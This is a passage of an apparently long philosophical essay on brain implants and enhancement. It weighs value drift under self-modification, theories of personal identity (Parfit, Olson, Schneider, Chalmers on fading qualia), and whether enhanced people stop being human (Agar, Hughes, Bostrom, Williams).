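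If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the ceiling is 10. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the ceiling at step 67, because the agent cares little about the distant future. Losing everything 66 steps from now counts today as a loss of less than 0.01, so a choice that leads there can still qualify as nearly perfect.

Slightly mistaken aims are less dangerous. If the agent chooses perfectly but its aims are off by 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 in this example, whether or not it can rewrite itself. The agent preserves its slightly wrong aims, so they get no worse.

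These are worst cases, in which Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite anything at any time and that nobody outside can correct it. They say that real agents needn't do so badly. The numbers don't apply to people, since nobody has a fixed formula for what she wants. But people do make small errors of judgement and neglect the distant future, so they resemble this agent more than the perfect one. A person could choose carefully at every step and still end up badly, which is a good reason to keep someone around who can correct her.

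In one way, people would find it harder to keep their values than the agents in these two papers do. Both papers assume that rewriting has no direct effect on the world, so the agent gets no outside reward for changing. Gandhi gets $1 million for each pill, and a real upgrade would also come with something its user wants, such as a better memory. Even a person with perfect foresight might accept some change in her values to get it.

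### Starting from a decent person

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discussed "augmentation", which means raising the intelligence of a being whose motives are already decent. He considered it as one way to get a mind far more capable than any human that would still want the right things. The philosopher John Danaher explains the appeal in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). A decent person already has good motives, while the other methods require engineers to write them into a machine or design a procedure by which it could work them out, and nobody knows how to do either reliably.

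One weakness is that augmentation would magnify the person's flaws. Danaher remarks that augmenting Florence Nightingale might be wonderful and augmenting Hitler a nightmare. Few people would choose to augment someone like Hitler, so the more likely problem is augmenting someone who is mostly decent. A postman who bears grudges does little harm, but he might do a great deal if he could outwit everyone he resented, even though his values hadn't changed.

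Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily cure the postman of his grudges. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A cleverer postman might well notice that his grudges were unfair, but this would help only if he already cared about being fair.

The other weakness is that upgrades could corrupt a person's values along the way. A commenter in *Superintelligence 14*, a post for an online reading group on the book, points out that brain injuries can greatly change someone's character, and suggests that added abilities could do the same. Danaher instead imagines a super-rational person who reasons his way to the view that human annihilation would be best.

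An injury is plainly a fault. The reasoner is harder to judge, because he would have arguments and the people judging whether he had gone wrong would be less intelligent than he was. They could reasonably refuse to act on his conclusion, but they would also have to refuse if he had discovered something true and important that they couldn't follow.

### Four remedies compared

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul did, thought people should ease into them and keep a way out, as a couple does by living together before marrying. For upgrades, the way out matters more, because Gandhi eased in and that did not protect him.

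| Remedy | What it helps with | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Impulse, sales pressure, a passing mood | After a lasting change, because a month later the user has the same new values |
| Trial use | Finding out what the upgrade is like | When the trial changes the person who judges it |
| Reversibility | Mistakes that the user still sees as mistakes | When she no longer wants to go back |
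| Outside review | Changes that she can't see in herself | When the reviewers have their own interests, or the same upgrade |

A waiting period helps most before the first upgrade, when the person still has all her old values. The option to reverse an upgrade protects her less than it seems to if she has to ask for the reversal, because the upgrade may have removed her wish to ask. If Gandhi took a series of pills that each made him slightly less opposed to murder, then by the time he had lost half his opposition, he could have an antidote and not want to take it.

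The remedies work better together. An upgrade might switch itself off after three months, and its user might then have to live without it for a few weeks before deciding whether to renew. Reversal would then be the default, and the person deciding would be closer to the one who first agreed. She wouldn't be exactly the same, because she would remember the three months and might have kept some habits from them. Switching off an upgrade could also be cruel, as Rita Leggett's experience of losing her implant suggests, so this approach makes sense only for upgrades that seem likely to affect what people want, and not for an implant that just improves hearing.

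Outside reviewers can judge what the user still can't. The best reviewer would probably be someone like the Russian's wife, who knew the user before the upgrade and can veto one or two large decisions, but not the user's opinions. Reviewers will tend to be conservative, and some will mistake growth for damage. They also have to come from outside the group that gets the upgrade. If everyone in an office or a family got the same implant in the same month, nobody there could compare them with an unchanged colleague or relative, so some of them would be wise to wait a few years.

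## Whether the enhanced individual would be the same person

The five tests of control depend on the assumption that the person who chooses an upgrade is the same person who later uses it. If a woman enters a clinic for an implant and a different person leaves in her body, the woman has died. She has not upgraded herself, and she does not benefit from the other person's control of the implant, however good it is.

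*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. Personal identity is this second kind of sameness, which makes someone at one time the very same person as someone at another. People often use "the same person" more loosely. Friends who say a man isn't the same person since his accident mean that his character has changed, and they assume that he still exists. Similarly, the Russian nobleman who told his wife to think of him as gone if he lost his ideals would still have felt his own pain after losing them.

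### Four views and three cases

The main theories of personal identity disagree most clearly about extreme upgrades, so it helps to compare three cases:

- Memory chip: surgeons add a chip that stores what a woman reads and brings it back when she wants it. They leave the rest of her brain alone.
- Slow replacement: over many years, surgeons swap her whole brain, bit by bit, for chips that do the same work.
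- Scanned copy: a machine records the state of her brain and destroys it, and a computer then runs a copy.

The most popular theory is psychological continuity. Its early form, usually credited to John Locke, was that a person is the same person as anyone in the past whose experiences she can remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a case where this leads to a contradiction. A student pays a library fine and remembers it as a middle-aged lawyer. In old age, she remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten the fine. The old woman would then be the lawyer, and the lawyer would be the student, but the old woman would not be the student, which is impossible.

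Parfit repairs the theory by letting a chain of psychological connections link a person to her earlier self. A direct connection is a memory of an earlier experience, an intention that she later carries out, or a belief or desire that she keeps. Two days in a life are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections between them as consecutive days have in nearly everyone's life. A later person is the same as an earlier one if an unbroken chain of strong connections links them, the chain has the right kind of cause, and it doesn't branch into two people. The narrow version of the theory requires the normal cause, which includes a surviving brain, while the wide version allows any reliable cause.

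Supporters of brain continuity hold that a person survives if enough of her brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person, again without branching. On this view, she can survive the loss of the rest of her body.

The philosopher Eric Olson, in *To be human is to be animal*, defends a third view, animalism, which holds that each of us is a biological organism. He points out that the animal in a reader's chair has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If the reader were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and neither could tell which one it was. But if surgeons moved a woman's brain into a man's head, most people would expect her to go with it, while on Olson's view she would stay behind with an empty skull and the man would get a new brain.

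Parfit thinks a person should care whether her memories, aims and character continue in someone, not whether that someone is strictly the same person.

| | Memory chip | Slow replacement | Scanned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Same person | Same person, on the wide version | Same person on the wide version, if there is only one copy |
| Brain continuity | Same person | Same person if the new parts are living cells, doubtful if they are chips | Someone else |
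| Animalism | Same animal with a gadget inside it | The animal loses its brain | Someone else |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives | About as good as ordinary survival, if the copy is conscious |

All four views agree about the memory chip, the only one of the three that is close to anything people are building. Olson reaches this verdict by an unusual argument, that a brain implant is like a bullet lodged in a man's shoulder. It is inside the animal but not part of it, because the body doesn't feed or repair it. Clark and Chalmers might count the chip as part of the woman's mind. They and Olson could both be right only if part of her mind can be something that isn't part of her, though anyone who accepts the argument about Otto's notebook may not object to that.

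Slow replacement is a harder case for Olson's view. He says that if surgeons replaced all of a woman's organic parts, the animal would shrink as more gadgets were attached, until it died. But if they replaced only her brain, the rest of her body might stay alive, and she would be that body on his view. Few people would agree with the implication that she was no longer thinking, even though the chips in her head still produced speech about her childhood.

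His argument about the scanned copy is stronger. Scanning a load of bricks and sending the file to Australia would not move the bricks there, and he thinks the same is true of an animal.

### One per cent a year

Suppose a woman of 40 has one per cent of her original brain replaced every January with parts that do exactly the same work. At 90 she has half her original brain, and at 140 she has none of it. She keeps the same memories and opinions after each operation, and she never seems to have died.

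Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, describes nearly this case. All of a patient's brain cells have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates in two ways. They can perform a hundred operations, replacing a hundredth of the brain each time, or they can remove all the old cells before inserting any new ones. By the standard of brain continuity, the patient survives the first treatment, as a wooden ship survives when carpenters replace its planks over fifty years, but dies in the second. Both treatments leave the same new cells in the same places and differ only in the order of removal and insertion. Parfit can't believe that this difference matters as much as life and death.

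Whether parts are replaced gradually or all at once sometimes affects what we call a thing. A choir that replaces one singer a year is still the same choir forty years later, whereas one that replaces all forty singers at once with strangers who have similar voices is arguably a new choir. Parfit could accept this and say that it is only a fact about how people use the word "choir".

His spectrum argument starts from a row of possible operations, each done all at once. The first replaces none of the patient's cells with exact duplicates, the next replaces one per cent, and so on up to a hundred. Suppose that the patient would survive the operation on one per cent, but that replacing all of him would produce only a replica. There are then three things to say about the operations in between:

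1. There is a sharp line. He would survive losing 61 per cent, say, and die if he lost 62.
2. He would survive every operation after all, including the last.
3. For some operations in the middle, the question whether he survives has no answer.

A sharp line is hard to believe in, and nobody could ever find it, because every patient would wake up sure that he was the man who had gone to sleep. Parfit prefers the third answer. He compares the patient to a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the rules don't settle whether it is the same club, nothing does, even if we know everything that happened.

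Most people resist this when they imagine themselves as the patient. If the man who wakes up has a headache, it seems that I will either feel it or not. Parfit thinks this conviction makes sense only if each person has something like a soul, which must be wholly present or absent. He accepts that souls might have existed but sees no good evidence that they do.

These operations use exact duplicates, but an upgrade is meant to change something. In Parfit's Combined Spectrum, the new cells make the patient more like Greta Garbo, and at the far end the surgeons have made a replica of Garbo. Suppose they did this to the woman at one per cent a year. Because each day's change would be so small, the connections between one day and the next would stay far above half the normal number. The chain would never break, and at 140 she would count as the same person with no memories of her own life. Parfit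 thinks direct connections matter more than the chain, so he could say that she had lost nearly everything worth keeping, even if she had technically survived.

### Two copies

Parfit's best argument that identity doesn't matter is a thought experiment about dividing a brain. Some people have survived with half a brain, so if surgeons moved a man's one remaining half into a new body, he would presumably go with it. Now suppose that both halves work, the surgeons put each into a different body, and two people wake up. They can't both be him, because one person can't be two people, and nothing makes one of them him rather than the other. So he no longer exists, although he is related to each of them exactly as he would have been to a single survivor. Parfit concludes that the man has lost nothing that matters.

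Scanned copies raise this problem because the same file can run on two computers, which would give one person two successors. The usual remedy is a rule that a person survives only if there is a single successor. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson shows that this rule has a strange consequence. If someone harmlessly scanned a man's brain from a distance without his knowledge and ran the copy, then under this rule the man would cease to exist in the middle of a sentence and nobody would notice.

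Olson also doubts that copying keeps what matters. He imagines kidnappers who scan him without harming him, start a copy on a computer, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. If copying preserved everything he had reason to care about, he should be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the copy. He admits that he could be mistaken about his own interests, but most people would surely choose as he does. This makes it hard to believe that being copied into a computer is as good as moving there oneself. The example is a weak objection to slow replacement, which doesn't create a second person.

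*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* describes a related problem for people who hope to become posthuman, or beings with abilities beyond any human's. They usually defend uploading their minds by saying that a person is only a pattern, which could continue in a machine. But then they need to explain why anyone should want to survive in that sense. If they keep the ordinary idea of survival, they need to explain how that kind of survival is possible. They could also stop promising survival and argue for posthumans on other grounds, as parents hope their children will do well after they are gone.

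### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks anyone tempted to merge with AI should take these disagreements personally. In an interview with Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she imagines a shop in 2040 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Her case against buying it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness.
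2. If they can't, then replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would end the customer's conscious life, even if her body went on chatting as before.
3. If they can, she still survives only if whatever makes her the person she is survives too, and philosophers disagree about what that is.
4. On some of the leading theories, too much replacement or too much change would end her.
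5. So she might be paying for her own death without knowing it.

Schneider's argument is about risk, so it needs only a serious possibility that chips can't be conscious or that the enhanced individual would be a different person, since in either case the loss would be total. She doesn't have to prove either possibility, or that any one theory of identity is true. She says she might try some chips if a brain tumour left her with a month to live, since she would have little to lose.

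The warning is less convincing about small upgrades. She would be very careful about adding even one chip, but a chip added to an intact brain replaces nothing, and a person with a memory chip survives on all four views. The risks are mostly those of any brain surgery, plus whatever the chip does to the person's character.

Schneider also argues against the idea that a person is a pattern. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, retells Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He expects to wake up cured, but after the scan he is still in his old body and still ill, while an android elsewhere believes it is Jake. So having the same pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person, and Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a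 continuous path through space and time.

That rules out the android but not the woman who replaces one per cent of her brain a year, since her head stays attached to her body throughout. Schneider told Horgan that, to be safe, she would stick to slow, biological enhancements. Choosing biological enhancements addresses the worry about chips, but making the changes slowly helps less, because a century of small changes can remove as much of a person as one large change.

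### Chalmers on fading and dancing qualia

David Chalmers, who wrote the paper about Otto with Clark, has the best-known answer to Schneider's worry about chips. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another and not on what they consist of. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) His first argument assumes the opposite and tries to show that this leads somewhere absurd:

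1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a man's brain, with every chip doing exactly what one of his neurons does, would have no experience at all.
2. Surgeons could get from the man to the duplicate by replacing one neuron at a time. He would behave in the same way at every stage.
3. Somewhere along the way his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch a whole mind off. No other law of nature has a break like that.
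5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which he saw dull pink and sincerely reported bright red. He would be rational and attentive, and wrong about almost everything he was feeling.
6. Both are very implausible, so the duplicate is probably conscious.

In the philosopher John Searle's version of the fading, the patient goes blind, wants to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly tell the doctors that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain is doing exactly what it did before, so no process in it could amount to his horror.

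The fading argument leaves open whether the duplicate's experience would be like the man's. The dancing argument is about that:

1. Suppose that the duplicate sees blue where the man sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten steps. Red and blue are so different that the experience must change noticeably in at least one step.
3. Build a chip version of the tenth of the brain that changes in that step, and install it beside the original with a switch between them.
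4. Each time someone flips the switch, the man's experience of an apple changes from red to blue or back.
5. The two circuits do the same work, so he notices nothing, even while staring at the apple.
6. A change that large could hardly escape someone who was paying attention, so the duplicate probably sees red too.

Both arguments assume that people are good at noticing their own experiences, and critics dispute this. Noticing is something the brain does, and Chalmers stipulates that the brain does the same things throughout, so the man would report no change even if his experience had changed. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in such a case. Chalmers himself says that running the experiment would be pointless, because we know what the man would say.

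Chalmers replies that the molecules in everyone's brain change all the time without affecting what the brain does. If such changes could alter experience unnoticed, the colours we all see might be changing now without our noticing. That seems a good reason to side with him, though he offers his arguments as plausible, not as proof.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, looks for an alternative to the sudden or gradual loss of experience as chips replace a man's neurons. If an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and only living brains can have it, then the pattern stays the same during the replacement, but it becomes less and less clear that it still counts as brain activity. Halfway through, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the man sees bright red, and he definitely has no duller experience instead. He therefore never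 definitely mistakes a faded experience for a bright one.

This avoids Chalmers's dilemma but requires accepting that there may be no fact about whether someone is conscious. Parfit accepted this kind of indeterminacy about survival but not about pain. He thought that whether a wriggling creature was in agony or felt nothing couldn't be a mere question of words.

Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion covers only chips that do exactly what the neurons did. Such chips could repair a brain but not enhance it. A customer who bought Merge would want the new parts to work differently, and neither argument establishes what that would feel like. Even if she were conscious afterwards, that would not settle whether she was the same person, because on Chalmers's view Jake's android could be conscious too.

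### Implants that supply thoughts

A person could also keep her whole brain and let a machine do much of her thinking. Christophe Facal's *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization* asks whether someone could survive as the same person if an AI-assisted BCI helped her remember, deliberate and decide. Facal finds that the BCI could preserve one part of what the psychological theory requires while weakening another. Her memories could remain available, whether neurons or the AI stored them. But if she adopted beliefs and intentions that the AI produced without reflecting on them, her later thoughts would depend less on her earlier ones, and the connections between her past and present would weaken.

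Facal, a doctoral candidate at McGill University, proposes two changes to the theory. The first is that it shouldn't matter what stores a memory, as long as it still functions as a memory. The second is that remaining the same person should require a stable pattern of beliefs, reasons and intentions that the person endorses, not an unbroken chain of causes in her neurons.

The first change seems right. The second is probably too strict, because people pick up opinions from newspapers and spouses without reflecting on them, and nobody thinks they stop being the same people. An implant would have to take over an enormous share of someone's mental life before her connections from one day to the next fell below Parfit's threshold of half. Long before then, she would have failed the endorsement test, and she would still be the same person even though her implant largely controlled her.

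### A life story of one's own

People who worry that an implant would make them someone else usually mean that they might not recognise themselves, rather than that they would cease to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the question of survival from the question of which features a person feels make her who she is. Those features can change while she lives on, and she may not actually have all of them. For example, a man who believes he is Napoleon may consider being an emperor central to who he is.

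*Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2011) describes narrative views, which hold that a person's life has the unity of a story. The philosopher David DeGrazia used a similar distinction in 2005 to defend enhancement. He argued that an enhanced person generally continues to exist but has a different story to tell about herself, and that she may change that story on purpose without being false to herself.

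Moderate upgrades threaten people's stories about their lives far more than their survival as the same people. Suppose two brothers fell out over their father's house, later made up, and came to remember the quarrel as silly. Then one of them gets an implant that lets him replay it word for word, and he hears how cruel they both were. On every theory he is still the same man, but he can no longer believe the story he has told for twenty years, in which neither of them really meant it.

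A person whose implant records his life may be better off with the truth. People revise their life stories after a divorce or a move abroad, usually without much harm, and an accurate memory could improve the story. Who chooses what he remembers matters more. An implant with a lifetime of recordings would have to play some before others, and its maker could set the order. If it kept playing his brother's worst remarks because upset people use the product more, the company would be helping to shape his life story without altering any memories.

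Losing an upgrade can also disrupt a person's life story. Rita Leggett said that she and her seizure-warning implant had become one, and then she had to give it up. By all four theories she survived the removal, so asking only whether she was still the same person would miss the harm it did to her.

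## What it would mean to stop being human, and whether it would be a loss

A person might survive an upgrade and still stop being human. Some researchers fear this even from brain-computer interfaces. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a literature review, quotes Demetriades and colleagues on the "risk of losing what makes us human". Other writers it cites reply that people have long replaced worn-out body parts with artificial ones.

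People who disagree about whether enhanced people would still be human may be using the word differently. "Human" can refer to a biological lineage, a typical human nature, a human way of life, or the moral standing that people have. Suppose a midwife gets an implant that gives her a perfect memory, lets her hear ultrasound and lets her exchange thoughts with other users, and she carries on delivering babies. She might no longer have a typical human nature but still have a human way of life.

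### Four senses of "human"

Biologists mostly treat a species as a lineage that animals belong to by descent, so a dog that never barks and has lost a leg is still a dog. The philosopher David Hull argued in 1986 that this holds for people too. Members of a species vary so much, and their traits change so much over time, that no list of traits fits all humans and only humans.

If descent makes someone human, the midwife is as human as she was before the operation. Implants are not inherited, so even if everyone had one for a thousand years, each new baby would still need surgery to get one. People with implants could become a separate species if they had children only with each other for a very long time, but genetic differences, rather than the implants, would then separate the two groups.

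#### Human nature

Philosophers used to look for a trait that every human had and nothing else did. Descartes proposed language, because he thought no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. AI models can now do this, which counts against his proposal, but hardly anyone thinks this made people less human.

Hull doubted that human nature exists, and asked why people had to be essentially the same to have human rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, philosophers still disagree about whether the phrase refers to anything. In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Machery (2008) accepts Hull's case against a defining essence but keeps a more modest idea of human nature as the set of traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. He compares it to the description of a bird in a field guide.

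Machery's list includes walking on two legs and fear at an unexpected noise. A woman who has lost that fear through a brain injury is still fully human, and Machery sees nothing wrong with lacking a listed trait. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but that belief is not on the list because people learn it from experience. The midwife's exchange of thoughts isn't on the list either, but we can't tell from this whether she is human.

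The philosopher Norman Daniels added in 2009 that a nature belongs to a population. Surgeons would have to change most people to change human nature. Changing the midwife alone wouldn't do it, just as dyeing one robin blue wouldn't change the nature of robins.

Even then, on Machery's definition, machines could remove traits from human nature more easily than they could add them. If implants stopped nearly everyone from fearing sudden noises, people would arguably no longer tend to have that fear, so it would stop being part of human nature. But if surgery let nearly everyone exchange thoughts, that ability would not become part of human nature, because it would not be a result of evolution.

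#### A way of life and a moral standing

People also call a life human because of what happens in it. Someone grows up slowly in the care of others, learns to talk, works, falls ill and eventually dies. The midwife still does most of this. If her implant also let her live for five hundred years and made speech pointless, her life would lose much of it. A life can be more or less human in this sense, and the word has always covered a wide range of lives, including those of reindeer herders and tax inspectors.

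Her moral standing looks secure whether it depends on being born human or on being able to reason or suffer, since she meets both conditions. It is less clear whether she could come to count for more than other people. Agar has argued that we can't rule this out, since people think they count for more than mice, and a being far above people might think the same about them. He takes this as a reason not to create such a being. Allen Buchanan replies that being a person is more like passing a threshold, and that those well above it count no more than those just over it. Nobody thinks a brilliant physicist deserves a second vote, so Buchanan's view seems closer to how people already treat each other.

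The verdicts change if nearly everyone has an implant, or if the person is a scanned copy running on a computer.

| Sense of "human" | The midwife | Nearly everyone has an implant | A scanned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Human | Human | Not human, unless copying counts as descent |
| Typical nature | Has most of the traits | Some traits may drop off the list | Has some mental traits but no bodily ones |
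| Way of life | Human, while she lives much as before | Altered for everyone | Doubtful, if it never ages or eats |
| Moral standing | Full | Full | Full if it is conscious, on many views |

Of the different senses of being human, living a human way of life is the one an implant threatens most. People would also be most likely to feel its loss, since few care about their lineage for its own sake.

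### Whether people see the enhanced as less human

People may not consult a definition when they judge whether an enhanced neighbour is still human. In *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) tested whether people dehumanize those who use products that raise mental abilities, meaning that they deny the users have normal emotions and liken them to robots.

In the first study, participants dehumanized consumers who used a product to exceed normal mental ability, but not those who used it to restore an ability they had lost. The more participants dehumanized users, the less they wanted the product themselves. In the second study, saying that the user wanted to help other people kept participants from seeing the user as a robot. The third study tested an online advertising campaign built on this motive, and the results supported the same approach.

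The word "cyborg" itself seems to create some prejudice. In the first study of *Disabled or Cyborg?*, participants rated cyborgs as cold as homeless people and far colder than able-bodied people, though most of them presumably knew cyborgs only from films. They rated disabled people with bionic limbs as more competent than disabled people in general, and no less warm.

People who experiment on their own nervous systems disagree about what makes someone a cyborg. *Pioneering neurohackers* reports interviews with 13 of them. Eight said that a cyborg must have technology that goes through the skin into the body, and only three would count someone who had just glasses or a phone.

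Ratings of humanness can also go up. In *Served by a cyborg*, Hess, Mende and colleagues examined how customers respond to staff whose equipment takes them beyond natural human limits. They measured "superhumanization" as well as dehumanization. A customer could plausibly do both at once, seeing a shop assistant with a perfect memory as more capable than a person but also somewhat less human.

These judgements can't show that an enhanced person is less human. A chip in the head that made its user less human would do so whatever her reason for buying it, but participants changed their view when they learned that she wanted to help others. Her motive may be good evidence about her character, but it doesn't change her species. People have also wrongly denied the humanity of slaves and foreigners.

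The experiments are better evidence of how people would treat the enhanced. If colleagues think an enhanced person has no feelings, they may stop asking how she is. Dehumanization could also slow the spread of upgrades, countering the pressure to adopt them that Phoenix predicts. But the advertising result suggests that companies could avoid this by showing a surgeon with an implant instead of a stockbroker with one.

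People's moral judgements seem to follow a similar line between repair and improvement. In *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, participants rated invented procedures that differed in six ways. They found treating an injury more acceptable than taking soldiers beyond every human baseline. They also found reversible procedures more acceptable, although reversibility made little difference to whether they called something an enhancement. They apparently valued reversibility for its own sake.

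### Agar's species-relativism

Suppose the midwife and her husband do the crossword together every Saturday. After a stronger upgrade, she sees all the answers at once. She may have gained pleasures that he can't imagine, but she has lost the hour they used to spend puzzling over the clues together.

Nicholas Agar, who would keep powerful machines outside the body, thinks radical enhancement would make people lose much of what they care about. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he bases part of his case on what he calls species-relativism, the view that some experiences and ways of living that one species rightly values may have no value for another. What is worth wanting for us depends on what we are, so we have little reason to want a life that would leave our values behind. Posthumans might have excellent lives by their own standards, but on his view that gives a human no more reason to become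 one than the happiness of otters gives her to become an otter.

Species may be the wrong basis for Agar's argument, though. Belonging to a species determines very few of a person's values, and a monk and a bond trader may want almost entirely different things. Agar can answer that they share a psychology, including attachments to children and friends that a posthuman might lack. He is probably right, but then those attachments support his argument and species adds little to it. So a person who had never cared for crosswords or children would have less reason to refuse enhancement.

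People also value some things that are beyond human abilities. A mathematician may badly want to understand a proof that no human brain can hold, and a widow may have wanted another hundred years with her husband. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which would partly satisfy such wishes. But people can want to understand more than the cleverest human ever has, so it is hard to see why the reasons to enhance should always end at that level.

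Agar's argument also gives nearly all the weight to a person's present values, and by Pettigrew's calculation, that weighting might rule out parenthood too. Agar could fairly reply that parents risk less by trusting their later selves, because they stay within a range of lives that humans know well.

Species-relativism shows at most that people lack a reason to become posthuman. To argue that they should also stop others who want to, Agar relies on the danger that posthumans would become tyrants over everyone else.

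### Hughes's reply

Agar argued against four defenders of radical enhancement, including James Hughes, a sociologist who expected enhanced and unenhanced people to share a democracy. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) says he has argued with Agar for fifteen years and still thinks Agar is wrong about people. But he now thinks Agar's argument works against artificial superintelligence, and against the "AI successionists" who would welcome machines as humanity's replacements.

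Hughes mainly argues that enhancement comes gradually. People adopted fire, spectacles, vaccines and statins without becoming a new species with its own interests. He imagines a woman who gets a brain prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People like her will arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas superintelligent machines are arriving "all at once" and even their makers don't understand them.

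Hughes has long thought that the boundary of the human was arbitrary. In *Beyond The Human Race*, he called humanness "an imagined community", and in *Human augmentation and the age of the transhuman* (2018), he said our uploaded cyborg descendants would have as good a claim to be called human as a woman with glasses and a prosthetic leg. In the new article, he still wants law and politics to admit beings for their qualities, not their ancestry. They would have to be willing to live with people in rough equality, he says, under moral codes that each side can understand. Machines might qualify one day, but they would have to earn trust first, under what he calls a conservative immigration policy.

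#### How much gradualness helps

Gradual changes can still add up to a very large one, as they did for Gandhi with his pills and for the woman who had her brain replaced bit by bit. Hughes is right that no single step would turn a citizen into an alien, but a hundred steps together still could.

His examples, such as spectacles and the dementia prosthesis, are also mostly therapy. They show that people can put machines and drugs in their bodies without leaving society, but they are poor evidence about a woman who thinks a thousand times faster than her neighbours.

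Enhanced people might not change one at a time. Surgeons would operate on them individually, but a company could send all of them the same new software at once. AI models have also improved gradually over many versions, so gradual arrival doesn't clearly separate people from machines.

The claim that enhanced people would still share families, laws and weaknesses with everyone else gives Hughes's case stronger support. An enhanced woman who can still fall ill has a reason to support hospitals, and if her brother is unenhanced, she has a reason to care what happens to people like him. Slow change helps preserve these ties because it gives relatives time to adjust and lawmakers time to notice problems. But enhancement might also remove the ties, even if it happened slowly. If she never fell ill and no longer needed anyone else's work, she would have less in common with her brother each year.

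By Hughes's own standard, a radically enhanced person could lose her place if she came to live by a code nobody else could follow. Hughes would presumably say that democracies could stop the process before that happened. They might, but they would have to stop people who had not yet done anything wrong.

Hughes's division between safe people and dangerous machines also doesn't account for people who merge with AI. If Musk's plan for such a merger worked, the alien mind that worries Hughes would be inside a person, and the state would have to decide whether to treat her as a citizen or as an immigrant. She would surely keep her vote, but the AI system's owner might influence how she used it.

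Hughes adds that billionaires are already hostile posthumans, because money gives them abilities that others can't match. That stretches the word "posthuman", since a billionaire who lost his money would be an ordinary person. But he is right that people can dominate others without any upgrade.

### Whether a posthuman life could be good for a human

Nick Bostrom, another of the four thinkers Agar discusses, argued in his 2008 essay "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" that becoming posthuman could be good. By a posthuman he meant a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He considered the capacities to stay healthy, to think and to feel. A posthuman in this sense could still belong to the human lineage.

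His argument starts from things people already want, such as keeping their health, understanding more, and feeling love and enjoyment more fully. He then imagines these improving gradually for the reader, who feels fitter, follows music and mathematics she once couldn't, and is stronger than ever on her 170th birthday. If each improvement is good for her and she remains herself throughout, it is hard to say when further improvements would stop being good.

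This answer to Agar works best for health, because a person who values being well at 60 has the same reason to value being well at 170. It works less well for the mind, because a great change in how she thinks could remove things she loves, as it removed the crossword. Bostrom's argument requires only that the gains be worth more than the losses, not that every part of human life survive. But the human and the posthuman may weigh those gains and losses differently.

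Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. A five-year-old can't see the point of most of what adults enjoy, but he would be wrong to conclude that he should stay five. Elsewhere, Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's test, by which something is valuable for a person if she would want to want it once she was fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. So a posthuman life could be good by our own values even if we can't yet appreciate it.

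The comparison is encouraging, but the boy was going to grow up anyway, and he has adults around him who were once children. We don't yet have anyone who has lived a posthuman life and can describe it. Lewis's test also runs into L. A. Paul's problem with new experiences. Perhaps only a posthuman could be fully acquainted with a posthuman's thoughts, and a posthuman might not judge by the values we wanted to consult.

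#### Williams on taking the human side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people need no further reason to care about humans as such. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, he rejected the comparison between favouring one's species and racism. Racists who have to defend themselves usually invent some other claim, such as that the other race is stupid, whereas people give and accept "he's a human being" as a reason every day. Williams thought that humans matter more to us, and that we can only start from our own values. He did not think that humans mattered more to the universe, because he did not think the universe had a point of view.

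He imagined aliens who were fairer and wiser than people and who decided, for good reasons, that the world would be better without us. He thought someone who went along with them would have missed something, and that the right question was "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer objected that people ask this same question in wars and racial conflicts to silence anyone with doubts. That is a serious objection to using the question to decide how we may treat outsiders. The objection is weaker when the outsiders propose to remove us, because even an impartial person may resist being removed.

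Williams's argument isn't a reason to reject enhanced people, though. The midwife is human by descent and lives among other humans, so his loyalty extends to her. Only someone who had already decided she was no longer human could use the argument against her. It gives no clear answer about a scanned copy or distant descendants with no human body.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* treats as an axiom that we should give moral weight to people in the far future only if we find their world recognizably human. An axiom can't be refuted, but the implications of this one depend heavily on who is judging. A fourteenth-century shepherd might have found a modern office baffling and its workers godless, but those workers would still have mattered morally.

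### Equality, authorship and too much mastery

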